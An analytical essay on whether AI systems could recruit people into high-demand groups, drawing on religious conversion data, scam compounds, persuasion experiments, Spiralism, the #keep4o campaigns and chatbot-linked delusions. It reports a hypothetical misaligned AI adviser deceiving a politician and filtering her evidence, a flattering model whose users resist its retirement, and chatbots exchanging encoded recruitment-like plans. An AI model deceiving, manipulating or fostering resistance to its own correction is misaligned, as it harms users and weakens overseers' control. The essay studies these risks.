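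Megachurches offer some evidence that low conversion rates reflect a choice to be selective, since some people who would refuse a demanding group will evidently join an easy one. But a leader who wants members to hand over their wages gains little from people who come for the music. Low demands alone also don't fill churches, as the Episcopalians' loss of members shows. Much of the public seems to have little interest in joining a church even when it asks for almost nothing.

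### Choosing villages at random

Random assignment avoids the main problem with all these comparisons, which is that recruiters spend most of their time on people who already seem likely to join. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2019) used it to study a Christian charity that teaches very poor families in the Philippines. The charity asked 160 pastors to choose two communities each. The researchers then randomly assigned each community to receive lessons in Protestant belief and values, practical training in health and earning a living, both, or neither. The course lasted 15 weeks, with about half an hour of religious teaching a week, and the study covered 6,276 households.

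Six months after the course, people the charity had invited to the religious lessons were more religious than people it hadn't invited. Because the invitations were random, the teaching must have caused the difference. Each pastor had time to teach religion in only one of two communities, so some people in the other would have become more religious if someone had been free to teach them. This is the best direct evidence that some people remain unpersuaded because recruiters don't have time to teach them.

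The effect was modest, however, and 30 months after the course the two groups were about equally religious. In a summary of the results, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018) report that the people invited to the lessons were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant at that point. The pastors had also picked communities where they presumably expected to do well, and only about 2% of the people surveyed said they were not religious at all. Moving a Catholic towards a Protestant church is much easier than getting an unbeliever to give up a job and move into a commune. The trial is therefore evidence against a hard limit on small changes of belief, but it provides no evidence about total conversion.

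A trial could separate the two explanations by varying how much time recruiters spend with each person. A church could take people who had come to one meeting and randomly assign them to spend either five or 50 hours with a member. Similar joining rates in the two groups would suggest a limit on persuasion, while a much higher rate after 50 hours would suggest that recruiters had been giving up too early. To distinguish reliably between joining rates of 2% and 4%, the church would need about 1,100 people in each group. The 50-hour group alone would take about 55,000 hours of members' time, or more than 27 years of full-time work, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a trial.

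## Which limits on human recruiters would an AI system escape?

In the year to August 2023, Jehovah's Witnesses preached for almost 1.8 billion hours and baptised 269,517 people, according to their *2023 Grand Totals*. That is about 6,650 hours per baptism, twice as many as in 1994. At the average member's rate of about 17 hours a month, 6,650 hours of preaching would take 32 years. If time is what holds recruiters back, an AI system that can talk to any number of people at once should do far better.

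### What the hours are for

The 2023 figure may be unusually high because the Witnesses resumed knocking on doors only in September 2022, after the pandemic, and the people they met then had little time to reach baptism. There is no later figure to compare it with, because Jehovah's Witnesses' *2024 Grand Totals* doesn't give total hours. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported changes to the practice of recording them.

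The hours members spent preaching also helped keep them committed. Stark and Iannaccone describe how members reported their hours to the congregation's secretary every month. Local leaders used the reports to rate each member's commitment, and those who regularly fell short lost the respect of the others. Preaching probably strengthened the members' own belief too, as Ofshe and Singer would expect. A movement that used software to do its doorstep preaching might save those hours but lose one of the habits that keep its members committed.

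According to the same report, members led 7.3 million Bible studies, which are regular lessons with someone who has shown interest, in an average month of 2023. That is 27 studies for each person baptised during the year. If a typical study lasted a year, about one in 27 led to baptism. If it lasted three months, about one in 108 did. Some of the pupils were probably members' own children, so the rate for outsiders must have been lower. Even among people who accept repeated visits, most don't join, at least when the visitor began as a stranger and the lessons are about doctrine.

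### A leader's week

The founder's time is scarcer than the members'. Aum Shinrikyo had at least 1,100 full-time renunciates by 1995. Spending half an hour a week alone with each of them would have taken its founder, Shoko Asahara, 550 hours, more than three times the 168 hours in a week.

Leaders get around this with recordings and deputies. Asahara's sermons could play all day in a follower's cell, but a recording can't answer a question or notice when someone is wavering. Deputies can, but they have interests of their own, and one of Asahara's ran off with $1.5 million. Deputies also take years to develop, as the Witnesses found in Murmansk, where a congregation of 800 had only one elder.

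Software that imitated the leader could talk to all 1,100 followers on the same evening and keep a record of what each had confessed. It would not need years of training in the faith. But followers may value a private word from the leader partly because few people get one, and it would mean less if everyone did. They might also feel cheated if they learned that he had not written the messages.

The leader would still have to make the decisions, and summaries of a thousand conversations would give him more to read without giving him more time to think about it. Asahara's weapons projects went wrong partly because he couldn't judge what his subordinates told him.

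### The same 5,000 hours

In the previous section's hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 1,000 have a 20% chance of joining if members court them, 9,000 have a 2% chance and 90,000 have a 0.1% chance. Suppose the group has only 5,000 hours for recruiting, or two hours a week from each of 50 members for 50 weeks, and starts with the people most likely to join. As software takes over more of the conversation, each person takes up less of the members' time.

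| Members' hours per person | People courted | Recruits | Share who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |
| None | 100,000 | 470 | 0.47% |

The software in this example is no more persuasive than the members. The number of recruits rises tenfold between the first two rows only because the members had been too busy to meet 900 of their 1,000 best prospects. After that the gains shrink, and in the last row more than 99% of the public still says no.

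People might be less willing to join if software had done most of the talking. If that halved each person's chance of joining, the third row would give 190 recruits, more than nine times as many as the first row. So a group that is very short of time could gain a lot from software that imitates its members fairly poorly.

The table leaves out the time of the people being recruited. If they need 50 hours of company before they have these chances of joining, courting all 100,000 takes five million hours of their time. Software saves only the recruiters' time. Someone with a job and small children may have an hour free in the evening, and if many groups used such software, they would all compete for that hour. Structural availability would then matter more than it does now, because it would be the main thing still in short supply.

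### Inside the scam compounds

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with workers they have trafficked and hold by threats, violence and debt. The daily work is much like a recruiter's, although the victims don't join a group.

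In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the money and handled the final stage, in which the victim pays. The researchers worked out these shares from insiders' accounts and figures that the division's personnel staff confirmed. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

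Workers dropped unpromising targets early. In the first few conversations, they had to find out a person's job, family circumstances and investing experience, and the team then decided whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, rarely answered, kept expressing doubts or never warmed to the worker. This is an example of the cost-value rule. If conversations cost less, the syndicates would presumably keep more of these people, though nobody knows how many would have paid after another month.

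From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. A few described trials in which one worker handled several conversations at once. None said that software had taken over all of the trust-building. The main obstacle was that coerced workers still cost less than the models.

High-demand groups may face the same obstacle. A company that replaces paid staff with software saves their wages, but a leader whose followers work for food and lodging would save very little. Gressel and colleagues expect software to become the better choice as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. A group with thousands of obedient members has less reason to switch to software than one with a dozen.

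The syndicates also kept the final stage for their most skilled people, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. If software delivered ten times as many trusting victims, these few specialists would become the new bottleneck. A religious group would similarly run short of houses, jobs and teachers for its newcomers.

### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment on the trust-building stage. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them they would chat by text with two people for seven days. One of the two was actually a language model. Participants were asked to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and both partners followed the same general plan for building a platonic friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

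Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app the model suggested and 18% (about four) installed the one the human suggested. Participants also sent the model between 70 and 80% of all their messages and gave it higher scores for emotional trust. One described it as "a very good listener". The difference in reliability scores was small enough to be chance. A few participants suspected at some point that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise.

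The gap in installations is about six people. Another ten of the 32 who started had withdrawn, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If we count them as refusals, the rates fall to about 31% and 13%. The human also recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

The human partners were not very strong competition, because they had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary university jobs, while real scammers have months of practice. The researchers had also told everyone to keep talking, so the experiment can't show how many people would have ignored a first message. Installing a free app is also a trivial favour, and someone who would do it for a new friend might never lend them £50.

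Still, the result suggests that software can do at least some of this work. Over a week of text conversation, a language model could keep up a friendship at least as well as briefly trained people could. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

### Faster talkers or better ones?

A much larger set of experiments suggests why software might have an advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. In most, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was human.

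The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have said in their place, improved their results by only one point, and that gain may have been due to chance.

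The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the coached debaters and was about as persuasive as a very good human. So its advantage came from escaping the limit on how fast a person can think and type.

That supports the idea of a ceiling on skill, though not on the number of people a persuader can reach. It also makes the result harder to apply to recruitment, because the AI won mainly by supplying more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Miss Lee's converts grew fond of the members while still doubting the doctrine, so more facts might have made little difference to them. But in a separate experiment on charitable giving, participants found the AI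 more empathetic than professional canvassers, and it increased donations over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. They detected no remaining effect on donations. High-demand groups counter fading belief by keeping members in daily contact with the group, and an AI system could in principle talk to someone every day. Whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect is still unknown.

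The data for testing this are only starting to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI systems and 770 Italian adults over four rounds. Four conversations are a better test than one, but still few compared with recruitment in a group like Nichiren Shoshu, where someone could easily have had that many with a junior leader in a week.

### What more hours may not supply

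The best recruiters in the Mormon figures were people the newcomer already knew. The newcomer can judge a friend of ten years by their record, and the friend will be embarrassed if the group turns out badly. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are hard to deceive because they constantly check who is speaking and whether the message fits what they know. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human speakers, who stake their reputation on what they say and lose credibility when they are wrong. It contrasts them with AI, which can sound just as fluent and confident without staking anything.

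People who understand that an AI recruiter has nothing to lose may discount what it tells them. Others may keep treating fluency as a sign of trustworthiness, because among humans it often was one. A system that someone has relied on for two years also has a track record, and may seem more like an old friend than a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

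An AI could also recruit through human friendships. If it won over one person, she could invite her sister, much as Bertha's neighbours followed her. The AI would then need to win over only the first member of each circle, but every later step would again depend on people.

Shared housing is harder to replace. Software can supply the daily contact that Miss Lee's neighbours had with her, perhaps at every waking hour, but it can't supply beds, meals or a common bank account unless somebody rents a house. Leaving an AI companion may be painful, but the person doesn't lose a home or a job by leaving.

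A newcomer at a weekend workshop also sees dozens of cheerful people who have already joined. Software might fake some of this. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment in which people became more open to an AI's arguments after a second AI in the same chat appeared persuaded. However, the experiment was about eating habits and relied mostly on self-reports, not on what participants later ate. The deception would also be hard to keep up if a newcomer asked to meet the other members.

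Physical presence matters in ways that nobody has measured well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rapport may count for more face to face, but they also cite studies in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text, and in which skilled listening over video added nothing. Those studies were about political opinions. A group member can also drive a newcomer to hospital or hold her baby, and conversation can't replace that kind of help.

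### Why some people expect AI recruiters to succeed

The simplest argument for worry is that AI companions could overcome the shortage of labour that limits human recruiters. Friends and partners seem to influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign has ever been able to give every voter a friend. If AI companions became common, whoever controlled them could do something close to that. The argument assumes that people would choose to spend a lot of time with these companions, and that this time would affect them at least a little like time with a friend does. It doesn't require the AI to be exceptionally persuasive.

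A second argument is that software could learn from more practice than a human recruiter gets. If one workshop guest in 25 becomes a lasting member, a recruiter who accompanies 25 guests sees about one success, which is too few to learn much from. Software could compare the results of a million conversations. This would help only if someone recorded what became of people months later, and if what worked on one person also worked on others. The coached debaters had this kind of feedback on their own conversations and barely improved. But they had only about 20 conversations each, so their result is weak evidence about what software could learn from a million.

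*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes persuasion without a human recruiter. Its main example is a politician who relies on an AI adviser that is nearly always right. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the mistake cost her state $40 million. Over the following month, the AI gives her reasons to think that a longtime human adviser is working against her. Her staff's reports and her constituents' emails support the same conclusion, because AI has shaped those too. When she asks for the opposing evidence, the AI gives her a weak version of it.

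The essay considers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, but the essay argues that they are already adopting it fast. The second is that people resist beliefs that don't suit them. The essay argues that trusting a very capable adviser usually does suit them, and that those who stop to check everything will fall behind those who don't. The third is that someone might expose the lie. But the AI may filter what the politician reads, and people have often held on to false beliefs while others tried to correct them. A rival AI could help if it had the motive and the opportunity.

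In this argument, the AI doesn't have to start a conversation with a stranger, because the politician already consults it every day. But the argument assumes that the AI is trying to mislead her and that nobody has taken effective precautions, and in the worst versions several AI systems work together. The essay also limits its claim to slightly outlandish beliefs, which are far from total conversion. Even so, turning her against an old and trusted friend would be worrying, because this is one of the ways coercive groups isolate people.

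### Why others doubt it

The political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, think that fears about AI and persuasion will probably prove exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and large, lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to bring about. The fading effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found fit this view. But it depends on people's attention habits staying much as they are now, and it concerns the public as a whole. A group could recruit 5,000 people in a city of a million, or one person in 200, while hardly changing public opinion.

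Other sceptics doubt that superhuman persuasion exists. They point out that famous politicians usually succeeded in only one time and place, and that good salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. They may well be right, and the AI that lost its advantage at human speed is some evidence for their view. Even so, an AI system could recruit more people than a human can, because software can easily find likely recruits and make many attempts. The invented group in the table went from 20 recruits to 380 without becoming more persuasive.

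People may also learn to protect themselves. In experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that an AI may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut its effect on their political views by about half, without significantly changing their trust in AI generally. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Perhaps people don't much mind that a message comes from an AI until someone suggests that the AI may have a motive. Even with the warning, about half of the effect remained, and a warning given just before a short chat may wear off over six months of friendly conversation.

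The most practical doubt is whether an AI recruiter could reach people and hold their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online platforms can demand proof of identity, and that few people outside a paid survey will sit through 14 minutes of argument with a stranger. Jehovah's Witnesses face the same problem on the doorstep, and being tireless doesn't solve it. The problem is much smaller for an assistant or companion that people chose for themselves and already open every morning for other reasons, so the recruiter to worry about may be whoever controls such a system.

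Both camps are mostly guessing about what 50 hours of friendly contact does that five hours doesn't. The trial described in the previous section would have taken a church more than 27 years of full-time work. Software could now hold those conversations, with a harmless goal such as getting people to join a choir. Participants would still have to give their time, and at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, 1,100 people for 50 hours and another 1,100 for five would cost about £730,000. People who talk to a recruiter for money also may not respond like people who talk to one because they are lonely.

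## Have people already been recruited through bonds with AI systems?

Many people already confide in AI systems, so a recruiter working through a companion app would not have to go looking for them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 2 to 24% for how common it is to use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. According to Pew figures cited in *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026), one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, as do one in five of those under 30.

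New systems can also reach people quickly. ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier digital product and had 700 million weekly users when Dohnány and colleagues wrote, though that total doesn't show how many users are attached to it.

None of these figures measures recruitment. The two episodes that come closest to recruitment both involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

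### Spiralism

In April 2025, many Reddit users began announcing that their chatbots had woken up. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbots that had taken on personas, meaning named characters that a model keeps up through a long conversation. The personas kept returning to the same themes, including AI consciousness, AI rights and a mystical "Spiral". Lopez named the resulting beliefs Spiralism.

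A typical case began when a user came to believe that a conscious being had emerged in their chats. The user then posted an introduction on the persona's behalf, usually followed by a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. Over the following weeks, the user posted less about their earlier interests, until nearly all their posts were about the AI. Many people described themselves and the persona as a pair, or "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. Some eventually stopped writing their own comments and only pasted in the chatbot's text, and one of them joked about being used as a copy-and-paste bot.

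Some of what they posted could produce more personas. "Seeds" were short prompts designed to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer files that described a particular persona, so that a user could recreate it in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default. So a stranger could find a seed on Reddit, paste it into ChatGPT, get a persona that talked about spirals, and then post seeds of their own.

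Most people don't seem to have come in through this apparent recruitment chain. Lopez writes in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update from March 2026, that the personas usually appeared without a seed. The vast majority of cases seemed to start with GPT-4o, though users could then transfer the persona to most other major models. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez later brought out similar behaviour in a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B. Its training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism took off, so it can't have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025.

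Many Spiralist accounts also drew little or no response to their posts, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on reporting by The Verge. Some users were writing partly for future AI systems, hoping companies would train new models on their posts. Spiralism therefore seems to have grown mainly because so many people were using the same product, and much less because believers won over other people.

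About 30% of the cases led to what Lopez calls a project, such as a website, a Discord server or a campaign for AI rights. That is a high share for something that takes so much unpaid work, but the cases cover only people who were already posting about their personas, not everyone who had such a conversation.

Newspapers and magazines soon called Spiralism a cult. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* explains that Lopez rejected the label because the AI systems were not acting together and people were organising themselves around their conversations. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone as saying that many of these people worked in tandem to spread their ideas. Both descriptions can be true, because a few enthusiasts may run a Discord server together without anyone having the authority to expel members or tell them where to live.

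### What public posts can't show

Lopez's estimates of the number of cases are rough. She had recorded 115 on Reddit in 2025 when she guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She later estimated that it had reached about 10,000 at one point that year, across Reddit and several other sites. That would be about one in 80,000 of the 800 million people who, by OpenAI's count, were using ChatGPT every week. Any such search would miss people who had the same conversations but never posted about them.

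Lopez's way of finding cases may also have made them look more alike than they were. She treated certain symbols, especially the alchemical triangles for the elements, as a good sign that a persona of this kind was present, so she would have missed someone just as devoted to a chatbot that talked about football. Her impression that heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible has the same weakness as the old claims about recruits in crisis, since nobody counted the people with these traits who used ChatGPT and were fine.

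Harm is even harder to judge from Reddit posts, which rarely show whether someone still goes to work or speaks to their family. Lopez thought that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that psychosis was the exception. She also saw people who seemed to benefit, and the effects she describes range from preventing a suicide to causing one.

Intent is the hardest part to establish. Lopez decoded an exchange between two chatbots, written in a simple computer code that their users probably could not read. It included a schedule for posting on social media and a first task for newcomers, which was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report the results. This resembles a recruitment plan, but language models are trained on a great deal of fiction about secret societies and awakening machines, and they tend to continue whatever story a conversation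 has started. The exchange is also not evidence that anyone followed the plan. Lopez thought the pattern had most likely emerged without any human or machine designing it, which is why she compared it to a parasite.

One reader objected to that comparison in the comments on Lopez's article. The reader argued that people who post a chatbot's messages because they believe a conscious being is trapped and suffering are acting out of misguided altruism, and that describing them as infected hosts leaves out this motive. It would be like describing Christianity as an odd kind of text that makes people copy it. Lopez replied that many users were moved as much by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Both motives also appear in human groups. Lofland and Stark's converts thought they were helping to restore Eden and were among the first to know.

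### Campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. People were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from those nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many posts did neither. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Only 31 posts described the change as forced on users, but 52% of these demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of the other posts.

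The posts came from just 381 accounts, but the campaign appears to have worked. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints at the time, and later said that some users had needed longer to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Aum Shinrikyo's members had worn down the Tokyo government in a similar way. But many of the GPT-4o protesters were also paying customers, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to listen.

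The second campaign, to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, was larger and failed. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could give two reasons). Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model.

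This can look like an AI system recruiting people to defend it. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return had clearly been written by GPT-4o, and found this unsettling. Lopez at first thought the model was lucky to have such devoted fans, but became less sure that it was luck. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

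The messages are weak evidence that the model had a plan, because people who use a chatbot for all their writing will use it for complaints too. But the warning applies even if nothing in the model aims at survival. If developers train a model to please people, and those people then make it hard to withdraw, the model becomes harder to correct. In August 2025 a few hundred accounts helped get the withdrawal reversed. When OpenAI tried again in February, after six months to prepare, several thousand accounts failed to stop it.

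### Delusions and secret missions

The clearest accounts of people acting on a chatbot's claims come from former users. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, told his story in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi, which led to a conversation about the nature of mathematics. The replies soon credited him with a new theory that could break encryption. When he objected that he had never finished high school, the reply was that an outsider's perspective was probably an advantage. Brooks phoned government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them.

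At about the same time, James, who lives in upstate New York, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI, and kept the work secret so that the company wouldn't find out. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know what he believed about it.

Neither man had joined anything, and outside information ended both episodes. Nobody in government answered Brooks, which made him doubt the discovery, and Google's chatbot Gemini eventually told him it was impossible. James read about Brooks in The New York Times and recognised himself within a few paragraphs. Other episodes lasted longer. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) reports that the screenwriter Micky Small's lasted two months, and one of the Reddit users CivAI quotes described six. Human groups win recruits over similar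 periods.

Psychiatrists have begun to see similar cases. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány and colleagues, is named after the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two members of the team, Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, have met patients at UK clinics with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use followed this pattern. The team proposes a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, partly because its developers trained it on ratings from people who like being agreed with. The user returns more confident, and the next reply builds on that confidence. Someone who finds other people stressful may also come to prefer the chatbot and see less of the friends who would have questioned the idea.

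To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result shows that the software adapts to a suspicious partner, but not how a real person would respond. The team also accepts that causes are hard to infer from individual cases, since someone who is becoming manic may well start talking to a chatbot all night.

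OpenAI estimates that about seven in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be showing signs of psychosis or mania, which NPR calculates to be about 560,000 people. Some of them would have these symptoms without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many cases ChatGPT caused, but it does show how many vulnerable people a single system reaches.

The harm can be severe in some cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach whose relative had been hospitalised, wrote to about 25 people who had posted about similar experiences. About ten replied, describing six deaths or hospitalisations in total. He, Brooks and others later founded the Human Line, a support group with around 200 members. One moderator's marriage ended after his wife began what she described as communicating with spirits through ChatGPT.

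### A bond without an organisation

These cases meet several of the conditions that Lofland and Stark described. The user forms a bond, contact can last for hours every day, and ties to sceptical friends may weaken. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion app. Their relationships with it mostly deepened gradually as they talked about themselves, though some users opened up much more than others. Nobody in that study was trying to recruit them. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues did test whether people would follow a request, but only a request to install an app.

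Most of these people had nothing to join. The wages that Miss Lee's followers gave up supported her and paid for more recruiting, whereas James's $900 went to the seller of his computer. Junior leaders in Nichiren Shoshu noticed when a newcomer missed a meeting, but a Spiralist who stopped posting might not hear from anyone. People in the #keep4o campaign shared an aim, but it was to keep a product, which gave them little to do together once OpenAI had decided.

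Leaving was also comparatively easy in practical terms. Lopez found that about half of the accounts she was following had stopped posting about spirals by March 2026, and many people had returned to their old interests. No one shunned them or kept their savings. Leaving could still be very painful. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after he learned the truth, and many GPT-4o users grieved for the model as they would for a friend or partner. Someone who has neglected their marriage for six months may also be unable to repair it.

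Posts about Spiralism fell sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, but TechRepublic reports that about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject that August. If her March and August figures are both right, hardly any of those who remained in March had left by August. This resembles the pattern in human groups, where most people leave early and a minority stay for years, although these people had no shared house or leader to keep them there.

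People could supply the missing organisation. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, has reported on self-proclaimed prophets who say chatbots gave them a spiritual awakening, and Pollak's *Spiralware* describes apps built around the same mystical themes. If a prophet had a few hundred followers who each confided in the same app, the group would have both the bonds and someone to direct them. Unlike a commune, it would be vulnerable to the app changing or shutting down.

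OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while people were attached to it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. That September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. It also presented a drop in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. A company can change how its model speaks to every user overnight, while a religious leader would need years to change how every deputy spoke to followers, and some deputies would refuse. The company could use the same power to strengthen people's attachment or to steer them towards something it wanted.

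OpenAI can control only the models on its own servers. Most of the #keep4o protesters wanted GPT-4o itself and showed little interest in alternatives, but Spiralists had been writing spores for months so that their personas could survive on other models. Some of those models are free to download. Gemma 3 4B, in which Lopez reproduced the behaviour, is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and Google can't recall the copies that people already have.
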